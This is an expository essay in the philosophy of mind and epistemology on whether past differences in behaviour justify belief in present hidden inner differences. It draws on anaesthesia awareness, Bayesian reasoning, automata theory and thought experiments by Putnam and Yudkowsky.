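# Can past differences in behaviour justify belief in hidden differences of inner state?

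## The question and the ideas it needs

Two people, animals or machines may behave alike today although they once behaved differently. Whether the past difference is a good reason to think that they still differ inside is a question in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. Philosophers have mostly approached it through the problem of other minds, which is how anyone can know what another being thinks or feels, or that it thinks and feels at all. Anaesthetists and researchers who study animal behaviour or AI models face the question in practice.

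### Two patients

Two patients lie on operating tables under general anaesthetic. An hour ago, a nurse put a needle into each patient's arm, and one flinched while the other lay still. The anaesthetist has since given both a muscle relaxant, a drug that stops the nerves from moving the muscles, and now neither patient moves. What may an observer believe about each of them?

A paralysed patient's stillness is almost no evidence that they are unconscious. Muscle relaxants neither sedate nor erase memory, according to the review *Neuromuscular Blocking Agents in Anesthesia*, so a patient who has received one can be wide awake and motionless. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026), in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, recorded the brain activity of six healthy volunteers who were first awake, then awake but paralysed, and finally paralysed and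 deeply sedated. The two paralysed conditions look the same from the bedside. Such wakefulness is rare in surgery. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, cites a large British audit that found about 1 case of accidental awareness in 8,000 anaesthetics with a relaxant, and 1 in 136,000 without.

The flinch is better evidence, but mainly of the depth of the anaesthetic. It is much weaker evidence of whether the patient is awake. Patients without a relaxant often jerk a limb or grimace during an operation, and anaesthetists take this as a sign that the anaesthetic is light. This does not show that the patient is conscious. Pandit knows of no report of a patient in this condition who also moved in response to a spoken command, and two observational trials, with 300 patients between them, found none. Anyone who claims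 that the two patients "differ inside" therefore has to specify which inner difference they mean.

### Inner states and dispositions

In this report, an inner state is whatever inside a system, together with its input, determines what the system does or experiences. Examples include a machine's setting, a belief, a goal and a pain. Behaviour is what the system does that someone outside could observe, including speech. A behavioural record is what people know a system has done in the past, whether they saw it or heard about it from others. A hidden difference is a difference in inner state between two systems that does not show in their present behaviour.

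Dispositions stand between inner states and behaviour. A glass has the disposition to shatter when struck even if nobody ever strikes it, so two objects can differ in what they would do while both do nothing. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing has the disposition to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about.

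A carefully packed glass is a problem for this analysis. It would not shatter if struck, but most people would still call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition, because it leaves the glass as brittle as before while blocking the process by which a blow would break it. A muscle relaxant works in much the same way on a patient. Whatever would have produced the flinch may still be there, but the drug prevents it from moving the muscles. A deeper anaesthetic removes the disposition itself, and the patient looks equally still in both cases.

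Some philosophers dispute this description. Choi and Gundersen hold that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck and has kept only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. The choice between these accounts makes little difference to the case of the patients, because on either account the relaxant has left unchanged something in the patient that would affect what happens if the relaxant wore off.

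Logical behaviourism, a doctrine of the 1930s, came close to replacing inner states with dispositions, because it treated all talk of mental events as talk of actual and possible behaviour. If it were true, two people with the same dispositions could not differ in mind, and any hidden mental difference would be a difference in dispositions. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, argued against it with the example of polio. When researchers found the virus, doctors concluded that some patients with every symptom of polio had never had it, because the word had always referred to the cause of the symptoms. In Putnam's view, pain is likewise the usual cause of wincing and crying out, and a cause can be present without its usual effects.

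### Three grades of "hidden"

Some hidden differences are merely *not yet tested*, meaning that a test exists but nobody has run it. Anaesthetists can test a paralysed patient with the isolated forearm technique, in which a tight cuff keeps the muscle relaxant out of one forearm so that the patient can still move that hand. Pandit stresses that patients seldom move it of their own accord. Some do move their fingers when a doctor tells them to. Until someone gives the command, the people in the room cannot tell a patient who would respond from one who would not.

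Other differences are *not testable at present*. Suppose that nobody fitted a cuff and both patients lie fully paralysed. The observer could record the brain's electrical activity, but most of the measures that Halder and colleagues tried wrongly classed awake, paralysed volunteers as unaware. Better instruments may make the difference testable later. Putnam's essay imagines another case that is not testable at present, the "X-worlders", who feel pain as other people do but have trained themselves to suppress every sign of it, including talking about it. An observer who had only overt behaviour to go on could not tell them from people who do not know what pain is. Putnam argues that it would be a mistake to call the difference untestable in principle, because someone might examine their brains. He imagines waves from the brain that a simple code turns into English.

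Differences in the last grade are *not testable by any future observation*. No question, instrument or later trace would ever distinguish the two systems. This condition is stronger than behavioural equivalence, which means that two systems would give the same outputs to every possible sequence of inputs from now on. Behaviourally equivalent systems might still look different under a scanner.

The answer to the main question can change from grade to grade, because the grade determines how an observer could find out how well a record indicates an inner state. If the difference is merely untested, the observer can run the test, and can also look up how often such tests have confirmed such records before. If no test is available yet, the observer has to rely on other cases in which both the record and the inner state could be observed, and assume that the present case resembles them. Putnam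 defends this kind of reasoning. Astronomers believe that there is cadmium in the sun because its light shows the lines that heated cadmium gives off on earth. They aren't expected to heat cadmium on the sun first, and rely instead on physical laws that have passed many tests elsewhere. If no future observation could show the difference, the observer can never check this case or any case just like it, so the belief has to rest entirely on such laws. The same flinch might therefore justify a belief about an untested difference but give little support to a belief about a difference that no future observation could show.

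### How much a flinch should count

Probability theory has a rule for weighing evidence, Bayes' rule, and for comparisons its most convenient form uses odds. Odds of 1 to 4 in favour of something amount to a probability of one in five. The University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes’ rule* states the rule like this:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are those the observer accepted before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those the observer should accept afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, here that the two systems differ, divided by its probability if the rival is true, here that they do not. If the ratio is 1, the evidence leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

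Some invented numbers for the patients show the rule at work. Before the needle, the observer gives odds of 1 to 4 that one patient is under a markedly lighter anaesthetic than the other. If that is so, there is an 80 per cent chance that one will flinch and the other will not. If both are equally deep, the chance of such a contrast is 10 per cent, since the needle may happen to hit a more sensitive spot in one of them. The likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 10, or 8. Eight times 1 to 4 is 8 to 4, so the odds are now 2 to 1 that the patients differed in depth, a probability of about 67 per cent. (The 80 per cent is the probability of the contrast given a difference, and the 67 per cent is the probability of a difference given the contrast. Confusing the two is a common error, which lawyers know as the prosecutor's fallacy.)

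A high likelihood ratio does not by itself make a hypothesis probable. In the University of Dundee's *5.9 Doping posterior odds*, an athlete fails a drug test with a likelihood ratio of 19. Only 2 per cent of athletes dope, so the prior odds are 1 to 49, the posterior odds are 19 to 49, and the probability that this athlete doped is about 28 per cent. The prior is far lower for consciousness in the patient who flinched. The audit puts it at 1 in 136,000 for patients without a relaxant. Even on the generous assumption that a flinch is ten times as probable in a conscious patient as in an unconscious one, the probability rises only to roughly 1 in 13,600. That prior is open to dispute, since Halder and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1 patient in 900 has an episode of awareness and can recall it later.

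The 80 and 10 per cent figures also depend on background assumptions. Sober (2000), in *Evolution and the Problem of Other Minds*, takes up the statistician I. J. Good's point that observations support or undermine a hypothesis only given further assumptions. Good showed that, given suitable background knowledge, seeing a black raven can even count against the claim that all ravens are black. If the observer learns that the nurse used a much thicker needle on the patient who flinched, the contrast becomes likely even between two equally deep patients. The 10 per cent figure then rises, and the contrast loses most of its value as evidence of a difference in depth.

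### The problem of other minds

Philosophers have usually asked a broader question than the one about the two patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* distinguishes a "thin" doubt, about whether one has misread what somebody thinks or feels, from a "thick" doubt, about whether everybody else is an automaton that moves like a person but feels nothing. Most of the twentieth-century debate was about the thick doubt.

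The traditional reply is the argument from analogy, which John Stuart Mill set out in 1865. Mill reasoned that other people have bodies like his and act as he does when he has feelings. Since he knew that feelings lay behind his own acts, he concluded that other people probably have feelings too. Critics objected that nobody could ever check the conclusion and, above all, that the argument generalises from a single case. Sober illustrates the second objection by pointing out that his owning a purple bow tie is no reason to think that you own one.

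A. J. Ayer answered that each of us has observed a great many links between feelings and behaviour, in all sorts of circumstances. But these observations all come from one person, so they don't rule out another body that behaves in just the same way without feelings. Sober thinks both sides were wrong to focus on the number of observations. He asks the reader to picture two urns of coloured balls in unknown proportions. A thousand balls from one urn give no information about the other if the urns are unrelated, but a single ball may be informative if their contents are correlated. The inference therefore depends on whether something links the two urns, and people are linked by shared ancestors. Sober doubts that the argument extends to extraterrestrials or computers, which share no ancestors with us. Any case that they have minds would have to start from their behaviour, without relying on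 our own example.

The main rival to analogy is inference to the best explanation. Physicists believe in electrons, which nobody can see, because electrons explain what they do see. Similarly, the argument goes, minds best explain how other people behave. Pargetter, who defended this view in 1984, thought the alternatives implausible, for instance that God controls other people like puppets. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* calls this arguably the most common view among philosophers interested in the problem, but denies that any solution has majority support. Melnyk objects that behaviour would not suggest minds to anyone who wasn't acquainted with a mind of their own, and he would combine this argument with the one from analogy. Some recent philosophers count testimony as a further source of knowledge in its own right.

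### What is different here

The observer of the two patients is asking whether two systems *differ* in inner state, a question that also makes sense for a pair of thermostats. The observer does not need to refute scepticism about other minds to answer it. The question starts from an observed difference in behaviour, whereas Mill started from a likeness.

That gives the observer a better start than Mill had. Hyslop, a defender of the argument from analogy, warns that like effects need not have like causes, so another person's wince might have a purely physical cause. He does trust the principle that like causes have like effects. This implies that unlike effects have unlike causes, which the observer of the flinch can use. If both patients had been in the same state and had received the same needle in the same way, they would have reacted alike. They did not, so something was different in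 the patients or in the needle, unless the contrast was due to chance. The weaker step is inferring that the patients still differ, because the contrast is an hour old and their present behaviour shows no trace of it.

It helps to split the question into three steps. The first is to ask whether the systems differed inside when they behaved differently, and in what respect. In the example of the patients, which uses invented numbers, the probability of a difference in depth was about 67 per cent.

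The next idea is persistence, the probability that an earlier difference in inner state still exists now. If persistence is one half, the 67 per cent falls to about 33, ignoring any new difference that has arisen since. Persistence can depend on the behaviour that revealed the difference. The British audit recommends that when a patient moves during surgery, the anaesthetist should first deepen the anaesthetic or the pain relief, rather than only add more relaxant. An anaesthetist who followed this advice after the flinch probably removed the difference, while one who gave only more relaxant probably hid it. An observer who knows about the flinch therefore most needs to know what the anaesthetist did next.

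The remaining step is to ask whether the difference, if it is still there, should affect what anyone does. A one-in-three chance that a patient is too lightly anaesthetised falls well short of knowledge, but it may be reason enough to give more anaesthetic.

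## Formal theory: when a past difference in output implies a present difference in state

In the 1950s, mathematicians studying simple computing devices worked out when a machine's past can affect what it does next. Their results apply to the two patients only by analogy, since nobody can list every state of a human body. But if a machine's states fit into a small table, it is possible to determine exactly whether a past difference has survived.

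### What an experimenter can learn from outside

A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed, finite number of states. Each input moves it to a next state, which depends only on the present state and the input. In the simplest version, the present state alone determines the output. A turnstile, for example, has two states, locked and unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a person pushing through locks it again.

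Rabin and Scott's *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959) describes a finite automaton as a black box with a typewriter keyboard and a light. Someone types a string of symbols and presses a button to mark the end, and the light shows "yes" or "no". The box's operation depends only on its states and the table of moves between them, however many wires and relays it contains. It needs no permanent record of what was typed, and the past affects its behaviour only through its present state.

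Therefore, if two machines of the same design showed different outputs at some moment, they were in different states at that moment, but this does not yet imply anything about their present states.

Edward Moore's "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines" (1956; the German word means thought experiments) is about an experimenter who may enter inputs and read outputs but may not open the box. Moore described a machine whose starting state no experiment can identify, even if the experimenter has the machine's full table, and even though for any two of its states some experiment separates them. *Automata* explains briefly that an experiment beginning with the input 1 can never separate states 1 and 2, and one beginning with 0 can never separate states 1 and 3. An experimenter with a single machine, or a single patient, has to choose a first input and cannot go back, so the wrong choice destroys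 the evidence. *Automata* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely physicists can know both the position and the velocity of an electron. With several copies of the machine, all in the same starting state, the experimenter could try both inputs.

Moore also considered an experimenter who does not have the table. Whatever finite set of experiments this person has run, some other machine would have given the same results but would behave differently in a further experiment. For example, a combination lock with two buttons might open only after one particular sequence of twenty presses, while a dummy lock never opens. The two behave alike until someone enters the right sequence, which is one of 1,048,576 possibilities.

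An upper limit on the number of states helps the experimenter because it limits how long the tests need to be. We can sort the states into groups by their output, then by their outputs after one input, then after two, and so on. If a round splits no group, no later round will. If all the states have the same output in the first sorting, no experiment separates any of them. Otherwise the first sorting makes at least two groups. Since n states cannot form more than n groups, at most n − 2 later rounds can split a group, so n − 2 inputs are enough to separate any two states that an experiment can separate. The lock and the dummy have 22 states between them (21 for the lock, counting how much of the combination someone has entered, and one for the dummy), which gives the twenty presses. An experimenter who knows the limit could therefore in principle finish testing, although it might take a very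 long time, and nobody has a limit of any practical use for a brain.

### When two histories count as different

A distinguishing test for two states is a sequence of one or more inputs that produces different outputs depending on which state the machine starts in. Two states with no distinguishing test are equivalent. Mathematicians extended the idea from states to histories, meaning all the inputs so far, which let them define "state" using only inputs and outputs.

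Rabin and Scott published a previously unpublished theorem by John Myhill and simplified a related one from Nerode's *Linear automaton transformations* (1958). In the resulting Myhill-Nerode theory, two histories count as different if at least one continuation leads to "yes" after one of them and "no" after the other. Otherwise they count as the same. A finite-state machine can produce a given pattern of answers if and only if the histories fall into finitely many classes under this rule. The number of classes is also the number of states in the smallest such machine.

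Suppose a box has one button and a light that is on whenever the number of presses so far is a multiple of three. The light is off after one press and after two. One more press turns it on in the second case but not in the first, so the box must be in a different state after two presses than after one, although it looks the same. After one press and after four, the light will behave the same way however many more times the button is pressed. Press histories therefore fall into three classes, and any machine that works the light needs at least three states.

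If some continuation separates two histories, every machine that gives these answers must be in different states after them. If no continuation separates them, the machine may be in the same state after both, or in two different states that give the same answers to every continuation.

A finite machine must also lose some of its past. Among any 101 histories of a machine with 100 states, at least two lead to the same state, because there are not enough states to go round. The loss is permanent. Rabin and Scott write M(s, x) for the state that the machine reaches from state s after the inputs x, and note that

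M(s, xy) = M(M(s, x), y).

The effect of x followed by y is the effect of y on the state x led to. So if two histories x and x′ lead to the same state, then x followed by y and x′ followed by y also lead to the same state for every y, and no later test can distinguish the two histories.

### A machine with five states

The machine in the table has five states and three inputs. One copy of it is in state P and a second copy is in state Q.

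| State | Output | Next state after x | Next state after y | Next state after z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | R | S | P |
| Q | 0 | R | T | Q |
| R | 0 | R | P | R |
| S | 0 | S | S | P |
| T | 0 | T | T | Q |

An observer sees the outputs 1 and 0 and writes them down. Then someone gives both copies the same input.

If the input is x, both copies move to R and show 0. They are now in the same state and will remain so as long as they receive the same inputs. The record of their earlier contrast is accurate, but anyone who infers from it that the copies still differ is wrong.

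If the input is y, the copies move to S and T. Both show 0, as they would after x, but this time the difference in state remains. The input z is a distinguishing test for it, because z sends the copies back to P and Q, where they show 1 and 0. In the terms of the previous section, the difference after y is merely not yet tested.

The record and the present outputs are the same in both cases, so an observer must find out which input came in between to know whether the copies still differ. Likewise, the observer of the two patients needs to know what the anaesthetist did after the flinch.

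The order of events also matters. Once the copies are in S and T, x no longer removes the difference, because it leaves both states unchanged. The sequence z, x does remove it, because it takes the machine to R from any of the five states. Mathematicians call such a sequence a synchronizing word. Pin proved a limit on the length of the shortest one in *Utilisation de l’algèbre linéaire en théorie des automates*. If a machine with n states has a synchronizing word, and one of its inputs, applied to every state, leaves at most 1 + log₂ n different states, then some synchronizing word has at most (n − 1)² inputs. With five states, 1 + log₂ n is about 3.3, and x meets the condition because it leaves only R, S and T. Pin's result therefore limits the shortest synchronizing word to 16 inputs, and here two are enough. In machines like these, a fairly short sequence of events can erase every earlier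 difference.

Once z is removed from the machine, a copy in S and a copy in T both show 0 whatever anyone enters. The two states have become equivalent, although a mechanic might still find a closed switch in one copy and an open one in the other.

Even then the record can be good evidence. Suppose the observer knows the table, saw the contrast between P and Q, and knows that both copies have since received exactly one input, either x or y. Both show 0. The observer now enters y. If the copies had merged in R, both will move to P and show 1. If they are in S and T, both will still show 0, and the observer can be sure that their states differ. The observer can also work out from the record which copy is in S, although no test on the copies themselves, now or later, would separate S from T.

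This belief depends on the table as much as on the record. A rival table could leave out z and T and have y send both P and Q to S. It would predict every output that the observer has seen or ever will see, but it would put the copies in the same state now. An observer who had only the outputs could not choose between the two tables, though one who had built the machines or read the plans could.

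Whether two states are equivalent depends on which outputs count. Rabin and Scott deliberately left out more complicated outputs and kept only "yes" and "no". *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra* (2022) discusses two machines, A and B, from an example by the computer scientist Robin Milner. Milner's experimenter cannot detect the difference between them, which the paper attributes to their design, since they reveal only whether a sequence belongs to a given set. Counting more outputs may change the result. If a meter reading also counted as an output, and it showed that the copy in S drew more current than the copy in T, the two states would no longer be equivalent.

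### Minds as Turing machines

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape, on which a moving head reads and writes symbols. Putnam, whose polio example counted against behaviourism, later proposed that mental states are internal states of such a machine, together with certain conditions on the tape. This view, machine functionalism, seemed to offer a precise way to describe mental states without reducing them to behaviour.

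Malicki (2021), in *A Formal Analysis of the Concept of Behavioral Individuation of Mental States*, tested that hope with a theorem. He counts everything about a machine's run except its internal states as behaviour, which leaves what is on the tape and where the head is at each step. A state is "behaviorally individuated" if no other state of the machine is equivalent to it, meaning that for each other state there is some starting tape on which runs from the two states eventually look different. Malicki proves that every Turing machine has a behaviourally equivalent one in which all the states are individuated.

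The proof merges duplicate states. If states q and q′ are equivalent, Malicki redirects the links that lead to q, one at a time, to q′. Each change preserves the behaviour, because the outputs that follow from q′ are the same as those that would have followed from q. When no links to q remain, he deletes it. He also puts the states in a fixed order and redirects links only towards the later state, which prevents the procedure from moving links back and forth forever. Without z, the five-state machine loses T in this way, and the remaining four states produce the same outputs.

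If a Turing machine correctly describes a person, with an internal state for every mental state, then by the theorem a machine without duplicate states accounts for the same behaviour equally well. Malicki allows that the original may be the true model of the person's mind, but nobody could know this without "some additional arguments". He concludes that within machine functionalism alone, mental states can be reduced to behavioural ones. So nobody needs to assume two equivalent states to explain what a system did or will do. Anyone who believes in such a pair needs other grounds, such as the builder's knowledge of the machine's table.

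The theorem is not evidence that the simpler machine is the real one. The four-state box predicts the outputs of the five-state box perfectly, but a person who opened the five-state box would still find T. Present behaviour may not reveal the state either, because individuation requires only that some input would bring out the difference. S and T are individuated while z is available, yet they look the same until someone enters z. Malicki's definition also covers every possible starting tape and every step of every run, and nobody has data that complete about a person.

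Malicki also applies the theorem to representational theories of mind, on which the tape is part of the mind. When Jones expects to meet Cecil at the railway station, the tape holds the representation of meeting Cecil, and the internal state makes it an expectation rather than a hope. Telling such states apart by "behaviour" then means looking at what happens to Jones's own mental representations, and Malicki thinks "representational dispositions" would be the better name. On this reading, the theorem does not tie Jones's mind to anything another person could see. It also does not settle whether equivalent states that are built differently could differ in what they feel like, a question philosophers have tried to answer with thought experiments.

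### Adding noise

People and animals do not respond in the same way every time, so the definition of equivalence needs probabilities. *Computational Mechanics* defines two histories as equivalent if and only if every possible future has the same probability after either one, and it calls each class of equivalent histories a "causal state". *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) applies the same principle to one-dimensional models of magnetic materials.

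When outputs are noisy, a single answer rarely shows whether two systems differ. If one system answers "yes" half the time and another does so 60 per cent of the time, independently of each other, their answers will match half the time. But two independent systems that both answer "yes" half the time also match half the time. Counting matches would therefore never reveal the difference, whereas a long count of each system's "yes" answers would.

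Noise also weakens the inference from past differences in output. In the five-state machine, different outputs proved that the states had differed, but with noise they only make this more probable, by an amount that depends on the likelihood ratio.

### Adding time

Two systems can have behaved differently in the past and behave alike now without contradiction. In *Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World*, Pollock discusses a similar puzzle about perception. He describes perception as a form of sampling that yields only "momentary snapshots". If something looks one way at one moment and another way later, the two appearances seem to support conflicting beliefs. The conflict disappears once each belief includes the time it is about. Likewise, "They differed at noon" and "they behave alike at one o'clock" can both be true, but the observer still has no reason to think that the noon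 difference lasted, or that it did not.

One way to get such a reason is to go through everything that could have removed the difference and show that none of it happened. *The Myth of Domain-Independent Persistence* identifies this as the first step in many solutions to the frame problem, the problem in AI of how a reasoner can work out what stays the same when something happens. For two copies in S and T, a complete log of inputs with no z in it would prove that they still differ, but logs of people's lives are never complete.

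Dean and Kanazawa (1989), in *Persistence and Probabilistic Projection*, use probabilities instead. A commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can safely predict that it will be gone by their next ride on that train, but probably cannot predict who will take it or when. Dean and Kanazawa therefore give each kind of fact a "survivor function", the probability that the fact still holds after a given time. The simplest has the form e^(−λt), where t is the time passed and λ is the rate of decay. In one of their examples, the probability that a truck is still waiting at a factory's loading dock falls by 5 per cent every quarter of an hour, reaching 0.81 after one hour and 0.44 after four.

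Persistence, as defined in the previous section, is a survivor function for a difference between two systems. With the invented numbers for the two patients, the contrast in output raised the probability of a difference in state at that time from 0.2 to about 0.67.

Suppose five periods pass, and a difference present at the start of each has a 0.9 chance of remaining at its end. The chance that it lasts through all five is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the probability that the systems differ now is 0.67 × 0.59, or about 0.39. An observer who had never seen the contrast would put the probability at 0.2 × 0.59, or about 0.12. The old record is now much weaker evidence of a difference, but it still more than triples the probability.

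Now the observer runs ten tests, and the systems agree on every one. Suppose that each test had a 0.1 chance of exposing a difference that was still there. A surviving difference would escape all ten with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, while systems that no longer differ would agree for certain. So the probability of a difference falls to

(0.39 × 0.35) / (0.39 × 0.35 + 0.61 × 1) ≈ 0.18.

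If the ten tests could not have exposed the difference, agreement was certain either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.39. Entering x ten times in the five-state machine is an example, because the copies show 0 every time whether they are in R or in S and T. The number of agreeing tests therefore means little without some idea of how likely each was to expose a difference. A single test with a 0.9 chance of exposing the difference would lower the probability to 0.06, further than the ten weak tests did together.

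### What the numbers assume

The calculation assumes that once two systems are alike, they stay alike. Suppose instead that alike systems have a 2 per cent chance of coming to differ in each period. After five periods the probability of a difference, before any tests, is 0.43 instead of 0.39. If the observer waits long enough, it settles near 0.17 for any pair, with or without a past contrast, so the observer would still have some reason to suspect a difference, but that reason would not depend on the record.

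Another assumption is that systems in the same state always agree on the present tests. If they agree only 95 per cent of the time, and systems that still differ in state agree 90 per cent of the time, then ten agreements reduce the probability of a present difference in state only from 0.39 to 0.27.

The ten tests must also be independent, because ten versions of one question may all fail for the same reason. If there is a 0.1 chance that this kind of question works on this kind of difference, and otherwise none of the ten does, then ten agreements provide no more evidence than one and the probability is still 0.37. The tests must also leave the systems unchanged, but some tests, as with Moore's machine, change the state they are supposed to reveal.

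The steady persistence of 0.9 is probably the least realistic assumption. Suppose instead that half of the differences are permanent and the other half have a persistence of only 0.8 a period. Average persistence over the first period is still 0.9, but after twenty periods 51 per cent of the differences would remain, compared with 12 per cent at a steady 0.9. An old record can therefore be much better evidence of a present difference than steady decay suggests, if some of the differences it might reflect are lasting.

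Dean and Kanazawa's system derives figures like 0.9 by recording how long each instance of a condition lasts and building the survivor function from these durations. If the durations fall into clusters, the rule has probably lumped together different kinds of case, such as patient and impatient truck drivers. A sudden drop in the function suggests that the rule has left out an event, such as an announcement that the factory is about to close. They also warn against counting the same cause twice. If the average persistence already reflects that anaesthetists often deepen the anaesthetic after a flinch, an observer who learns that this anaesthetist did so should not take that average and reduce it further for the deeper anaesthetic.

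All this requires someone to check periodically whether the condition still holds. A foreman can look at the loading dock, but with states like S and T after the removal of z, comparing outputs will never show whether the difference has lasted. Any figure for how often such differences last therefore has to come from knowledge of how the systems work inside, rather than from counting cases.

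## Thought experiments: differences that no later test could show

No experiment can provide an example of the hardest kind of hidden difference, one that no future observation could show, because confirming the difference would require a test for it. Philosophers have therefore relied on imagined cases, and one of the simplest doesn't involve a mind.

### The photon that leaves

In *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, imagines someone sending a photon, a single particle of light, into one of the voids between clusters of galaxies. It will probably never hit anything. Because the universe is expanding faster and faster, there comes a time after which nothing that happens to the photon, even being caught by aliens, can ever affect the sender. Yudkowsky asks whether the photon stops existing at that moment.

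Yudkowsky thinks the idea that the photon vanishes is silly, since it would violate the conservation of energy, among other laws. He argues that people believe a few simple equations because these explain a huge number of past observations and keep predicting new ones. The equations imply that the photon continues on its way, so anyone who believes them is committed to believing that too. If a law L implies a claim E, then P(E) is at least as high as P(L). Strictly, the equations imply that this photon continues only when we add that someone sent it and that its path was clear. The belief therefore depends on a record as well as on a law, just as a belief about the two patients would.

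The rival hypothesis, that photons vanish once nobody can reach them, requires an extra law. Yudkowsky measures the simplicity of a theory by the length of its shortest description. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down is one of 2¹⁰⁰ possible theories of that length, so it starts with a probability of around 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Another billion galaxies would not lengthen the description, because the same equations cover them, but a rule about vanishing photons would. If that rule took 20 bits, it would make the theory about a million times less probable, and no observation could ever offset the reduction.

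Yudkowsky calls the photon an implied invisible, an unobservable thing that follows from well-tested general laws. An additional invisible is an unobservable thing that someone assumes without support from such laws. One of his examples is a photon that the Flying Spaghetti Monster, the deity of a parody religion, eats on the way. An additional invisible need not be absurd, though. Another example is a photon that hits a speck of dust, if the believer has no reason to think it did. Yudkowsky suggests leaving such a claim at its prior probability, and doubts that it is worth tracking at all.

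His later essay *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012) explains how people can talk about things they will never meet again. A spaceship that has crossed the same horizon no longer affects us, but someone may have seen the shipyard that built it. We can trace the causes back from what that person saw to the shipyard, then forward to the ship. We trust the forward step because other objects have continued to exist when we checked. In the case of the two patients, the flinch corresponds to the shipyard.

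### Laws that could preserve an inner difference

Some hidden differences meet this standard easily. Once the input z is removed from the five-state machine, no test can distinguish a copy in S from a copy in T, but an observer with the machine's table and a log of the inputs can still know that they differ. The difference is an implied invisible because it follows from a law (the table) and a record (the log).

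For minds it is harder to find a suitable law. Physics conserves energy and electric charge, but no known law conserves pains, beliefs or intentions. People forget, recover and change their minds. The best available laws are statistical, such as how quickly the body clears an anaesthetic, and they imply only that a difference of a given kind lasts with a certain probability. Suppose the observer is 95 per cent sure of a rule that such differences last an hour in 60 per cent of cases, and gives the original difference a probability of 0.67. Then the probability that it still exists is at least 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.67, or about 0.38. (It may be higher, because the difference could have lasted even if the rule is wrong.)

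This calculation assumes that someone has counted how often such differences last. At the hardest grade nobody can do this, so support for the law has to come from elsewhere. Physics and biology can provide it if the difference has a physical carrier. For example, if the two patients have different scars and then travel beyond the horizon, what we know about skin implies that their scars still differ. But suppose that, by a fluke, the particles in one patient's body come to have exactly the same arrangement as those in the other's. No physical difference then remains between them. Anyone who thinks that one of them still feels something the other does not is adding another invisible difference, however vivid the earlier flinch was. They need a law by which past feelings leave a trace outside the body, and nobody has tested such a law.

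### Does the claim mean anything?

Verificationists hold that a claim about the world has meaning only if its truth would make a difference to possible experience. On their view, someone who insists that the photon survives and someone who insists that it vanishes are arguing about nothing. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a post from 2020 on the online forum LessWrong, defends a strong form of this view against Yudkowsky. It distinguishes the map, a person's model of the world, from the territory, the world itself. The argument comes down to this:

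1. A claim about what really exists has meaning only if it changes what someone should expect to experience.
2. A map that includes the photon gives the same predictions whether or not its owner adds that the photon really exists.
3. So the addition is meaningless.

The author applies this to visible objects too, arguing that if a map predicts every experience of a tree, adding the claim that the tree exists gains nothing. The author also argues that Yudkowsky's own preference for simplicity counts against him, because "these equations describe the universe" is a more complicated claim than "these equations describe my expectations".

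If the argument is sound, the claim that two systems "still differ inside" is neither true nor false when nothing will ever distinguish them. The author accepts that even the question of whether other people have inner experiences would then be incoherent. But verificationists can use records like anyone else when a later test is possible, because the records affect what result they should expect.

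Several commenters object that the principle is meaningless by its own standard, because the claim that only predictive claims have meaning predicts nothing. The author replies that the principle is an account of meaning rather than a belief, and that it applies only to claims about existence, which it does not make. One commenter considers this a dodge. The restriction removes the contradiction but weakens the case for premise 1. If mathematics and definitions can mean something without predicting anything, we need a separate reason why claims about existence cannot. The author mostly offers a challenge to define "really exists" without circularity or appeal to predictions. One commenter responds that "exists" may be a primitive, a word so basic that it cannot be defined in other terms. The author thinks a primitive would be odd if it were useless for prediction and nobody could have evidence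 for it.

The commenter who calls "exists" a primitive also imagines rolling a die, seeing a six and then erasing the memory. The author says that "it was a six" then becomes meaningless, because the result no longer matters to any future prediction. This answer is consistent, but it applies to claims about past behaviour as well as to claims about hidden differences. If every trace of the needle disappeared, "one patient flinched" would become meaningless too, although it was a plain report an hour earlier. That seems a better reason to doubt premise 1 than to doubt that the patient flinched.

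Another objection is that if a detector nobody has invented yet could give meaning to sentences that now have none, nobody could know today which sentences are meaningful. The author replies that a prediction about a future detector already changes what people should expect to see, so it has meaning now. On this view, differences that merely can't be tested at present are still meaningful.

Finally, some commenters argue that a real world explains why prediction works. They say observations must come from somewhere and must contain patterns, since no method can extrapolate from pure noise. The author compares two explanations of why induction tends to work: the universe exists and is simple, or inductive formulas predict observations well. Both have the same form, and the second does not assume a universe. But the second also does little more than restate the success that needed explaining.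 The first adds a source for the observations but does not explain how that source produces the patterns, so this exchange does not settle the question.

The conclusion follows from the premises and few people would dispute premise 2, so the disagreement is about premise 1. Anyone who rejects premise 1 can hold that an untestable difference is real, but still needs a record and a tested law to justify believing in that difference.

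### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam's X-worlders suppress even talk of pain. He built up to them from a milder case, the "super-spartans", who never wince, scream or sweat but will admit in pleasant, even voices that they are in agony. They dislike pain as much as anyone, and behaving this way takes a great effort of will. To answer the objection that their children must still cry, Putnam imagines that after millions of years the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' views on showing pain.

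He argues that if pain were a matter of actual and potential behaviour, as behaviourists claim, it would be a contradiction to suppose that someone was in pain without behaving in any of the relevant ways. But in the story of the X-worlders, we suppose exactly this without contradiction, so he concludes that pain must be something else.

A behaviourist may reply that the story only seems to make sense. Putnam had already challenged this kind of reply by imagining one adult super-spartan who adopts our customs, begins to wince, and reports that his pains are no more intense than before. A behaviourist could then allow that the whole species feels pain, since one member has shown the usual signs. But this would mean that we could properly say the others feel pain only because this one man had lived.

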